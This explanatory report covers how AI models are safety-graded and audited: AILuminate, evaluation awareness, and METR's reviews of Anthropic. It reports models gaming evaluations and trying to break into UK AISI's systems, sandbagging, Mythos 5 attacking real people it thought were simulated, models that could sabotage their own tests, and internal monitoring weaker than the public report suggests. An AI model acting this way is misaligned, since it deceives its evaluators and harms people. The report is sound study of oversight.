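AILuminate, which MLCommons launched in December 2024, is probably the closest thing to a crash-test rating for AI models. MLCommons is an engineering consortium whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, so it grades some of its members' products.

The test has about 24,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in twelve categories, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, privacy and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons publishes half of the prompts for practice and keeps the other half secret for the official grade. It uses other AI models to check whether each answer breaks a written standard, and bases the grade on the share of answers that do.

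| Grade | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1 per cent |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

The reference rate comes from two small models that anyone can download. Suppose they give harmful answers to 2 per cent of the roughly 12,000 hidden prompts, or about 240. A system would then need fewer than 120 harmful answers for Very Good and fewer than 12 for Excellent. If the judging models wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand, even a system that gave no harmful answers would miss the top grade about half the time.

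No system received a rating of Excellent in the first round. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and small models from Google and Microsoft received Very Good. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the largest version of Meta's Llama received Good, and OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, received Poor. The developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are more useful for illustrating the method than for choosing a model.

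The MLCommons grades improve on the scorecards because they don't depend on what a company writes about itself, but they measure something quite narrow. A chatbot that refused every request, including harmless ones, would be graded Excellent, just as IIHS wouldn't mark down a car that chimed constantly. The main test also sends each prompt only once, while someone who means harm can rephrase a request and try again. When MLCommons tried a draft test with more deceptive prompts in 2025, most models did worse.

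AILuminate also provides little evidence about the disasters that the safety frameworks cover. MLCommons designed it to test chatbots' replies to single messages, so it can't show whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack or would work against its own developer.

### Leaked questions and changing products

Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, so a published test question can accidentally end up in the training data. The model may then do better on that question without improving on new ones. Hidden prompts reduce this risk but don't remove it. Many models run only on their developer's computers, so a rater has to send the hidden prompts there, and the developer could keep a copy. MLCommons can at least compare a system's results on the public and hidden halves of its test. A system that does much better on the public half has probably learned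 the questions.

Raters may also test a different product from the one people use. They usually reach a model through its API, the interface that programmers use. The consumer app may add standing instructions, filters, a memory of earlier conversations, or the ability to search the web and run programs. A grade for the API model can therefore be too low for an app with good filters and too high for one with powerful tools.

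Developers can also change the model, the filters or the instructions at any time, often under the same product name. IIHS has the same problem with Tesla's software, but AI raters can deal with it more easily because they can rerun thousands of prompts without needing another car. A rater could repeat the test every week on an unannounced day and publish the date and version beside each grade, since a grade without them is hard to interpret after even a few months.

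Models sometimes pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models, often before their release. It has caught models trying to cheat in its capability evaluations, and it regards its counts as minimums because its detector may have missed some cases. In one cyber test, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually attempted to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute probably learned more about the model's conduct from this incident than it would have from a valid score.

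Cheating of this kind makes a capability score too high, which at least errs on the side of caution if the score is meant to warn of danger. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is more worrying because it makes a dangerous model look harmless.

### When a model suspects a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers who read it sometimes find a model considering whether it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes findings on it. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developer intends.

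To interpret the 96 per cent figure, a rater would need to know how often, if at all, Mythos 5.2 raises the possibility of a test during ordinary work. If it did so in 95 per cent of real tasks, that behaviour would be nearly useless for telling tests from real use.

A model that reliably recognises tests might still behave the same way in them as elsewhere, just as a driver already under the speed limit has no reason to slow down on seeing a police car. Unlike Volkswagen's software, evaluation awareness can appear without anyone designing it and without changing behaviour.

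Evaluators can check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test by comparing runs in which it mentions one with runs in which it doesn't. At the rate UK AISI found, though, only about 4 runs in 100 would contain no mention of a test, and in those the model may have been suspicious without writing it down. Reporting awareness and behaviour separately helps, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) did for four models. Making tests so realistic that a model can't distinguish them from real work would help more.

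Suspecting that it is being tested can make a model behave worse. In July 2026 an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task during one of UK AISI's cyber evaluations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned invalidly that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

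Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, though a developer might want to dismiss it because the model thought nobody was real. Their advice seems right, given that Mythos 5 had been wrong about the real people in July. When a model suspects a test, its good behaviour may come from its general tendencies or from the suspicion, so a good result deserves less weight than a bad one.

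Researchers know about all this largely because they can read the models' reasoning, which they may not always be able to do. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy explainer from IAPS, adds that competition could push developers towards designs without readable reasoning. It also notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems used to evaluate them. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, could sabotage its own test while doing this work.

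The EU's code of practice requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, including by sandbagging, and to allow a safety margin for uncertainty (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo argues that evaluation awareness is a reason to give evaluators deeper access. It sells model evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument is sound. If a model's behaviour in a test can't establish how it behaves elsewhere, evaluators need to see the records, held only by the developer, of how the model was trained and what it has done in real use.

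### What METR saw in Anthropic's private report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The argument includes claims about the models, such as that they are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and about the safeguards, such as that monitoring would probably limit the damage if a model misbehaved inside the company. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

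The public version of Anthropic's Risk Report leaves out some passages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the internal version and published its assessment on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call their review relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. They used much the same method as SaferAI, but with a more complete document.

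Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of 15 July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave much less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a high risk if there had been one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

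This is only partly reassuring. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as they become more capable unless the safeguards improve too. Similarly, a rater who gave a car a good grade because its engine was too weak to reach a dangerous speed would have to withdraw the grade when the maker fitted a more powerful engine.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), gives the fullest account of the reviewers' criticisms outside the review itself. The reviewers thought Anthropic's benchmark for covert abilities was a poor guide to whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. Later incidents had involved behaviour that the benchmark missed. At least one incident also fell into a category of hidden misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which cast doubt on the whole argument.

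The internal version also described past cases of worrying behaviour and how the monitoring had responded. Anthropic had removed these examples from the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested and the risk of a model sabotaging safety research was higher. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the removed items and have people attack the monitoring system from end to end to find its weaknesses.

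This is direct evidence that public documents can mislead a careful reader. FLI and SaferAI could have read all of the public version closely without learning what changed the reviewers' minds. The omission was not necessarily dishonest, since a detailed account of a monitoring failure may help someone exploit it. But the omission made the company look safer, and outsiders could not correct for it.

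Access also lets evaluators check the reasoning behind a claim. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI taking over research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests.

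### A verdict without most of its evidence

In a second investigation, from August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR saw a lot of information but couldn't publish much of it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, records from training and time with researchers, and could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

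Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's public report in August had said that research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the company had plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

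The public wording was accurate but left out the doubt, which mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for risks from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Readers can't easily check this judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make everyone less safe, but a company would also want such redactions for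 purely commercial reasons. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

In September, Cotra (2026) had warned about this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that AI companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views. Publishing the evidence would also let people judge the evaluators, because a lenient evaluator and a rigorous one look much the same from outside if they publish only their verdicts.

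### Two sets of terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) a closer arrangement that gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared such evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. The October review came out five days later, but under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

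In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. The table compares these terms with Anthropic's terms for METR, as 春夏冬 describes them.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six METR staff with company hardware and desks | A separate team from each assessor, such as six people from Apollo for four months |
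| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Some of what OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the assessment |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, details of model architecture | An agreed subject for each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto it | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
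| Explaining the gaps | METR can state what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

METR has a better chance of finding something nobody expected under Anthropic's terms than under OpenAI's. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. OpenAI's assessors can investigate in detail, but only in areas OpenAI has agreed to. For example, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but this phase of the work doesn't cover smaller runs.

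Apollo is to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would catch them. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't answer. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The restriction on publishing employees' statements keeps rumours out of the reports but makes employees less useful as sources.

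Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access, like Anthropic's, that chief executive Sam Altman promised on 12 September. He also points out that Goodfire's work will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look more like contract work than inspection. Goodfire will also publish some findings.

Neither company's terms guarantee that readers will see the evidence. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but it can request one for the evidence behind a conclusion. Anthropic's new categories are narrower than its rights over METR's November assessment, from which it could redact any non-public information. Whether the new terms lead to more openness depends on how Anthropic interprets them, since it has the final say on which information falls into a category.

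Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. In the lowest of its three tiers, it chooses what information they see and must approve what they publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, reviewed part of the February risk report under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact SecureBio's work. SecureBio still received an unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's model was very small for known chemical and biological weapons, and low but quite uncertain for new ones.

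### Evaluators who need permission

IIHS can buy a car even if its maker disliked the last rating. An inspector of AI developers needs the company's permission to see training records or monitoring logs, and the company can decline to renew that permission.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing its own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the much stricter standard that financial auditors have to meet.

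These are serious objections, and the comparison with bank examiners is too generous because a bank can't tell its regulator to leave. But METR's published work doesn't read like that of a captured evaluator. METR disputed Anthropic's evidence in May, its monitoring in October and its account of the threshold in November. METR also has some protection because a company that dismissed an evaluator after such reviews would attract attention. That protection is weaker against small concessions that nobody outside would notice, such as softening a sentence or deciding not to make a request.

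Money is another source of pressure. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models and safeguards, and that Anthropic said when announcing the arrangement that evaluations shouldn't be funded this way. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source of funding exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic is also discussing trials with METR and other nonprofits in which the evaluators would pay for their own work.

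Euro NCAP also tests cars at their makers' expense, but it follows a published protocol that the makers can't change. AI inspection has no similar protocol. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found that both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence were in question. Without a common method, one company's clean report can't be compared with another's.

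METR tried something closer to a common method in a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all during the same month. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the pilot, which examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act outside their developers' control. Except where METR noted otherwise, redactions mattered little to the report's conclusions. Repeating the pilot every year would give the public results to compare across companies, though any of the four could decline to take part the next time.

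### Audits by law and by promise

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. The law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any American state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

A legal duty is clearly better than an invitation, but its value depends largely on what the auditors check. If they only confirm that a company followed its own policy, the company can make the audit easy by writing a vague policy. An annual audit may also be slow for this industry. For example, UK AISI was investigating Mythos 5's behaviour in July 2026 and had published results for Mythos 5.2 by early December.

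The White House has set a much earlier deadline. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The audits are part of a voluntary accord the companies signed in September, so it isn't clear what would happen to a company that missed the date. The list leaves out DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, four of the six companies with the lowest grades in FLI's index.

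As Anthropic describes the accord, the companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". That wording is loose enough that Anthropic and OpenAI may already have kept the pledge. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of keeping its commitment, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The deadline could have more effect on companies that have shown less interest in outside inspection. It falls a month before the accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before the standards are settled.
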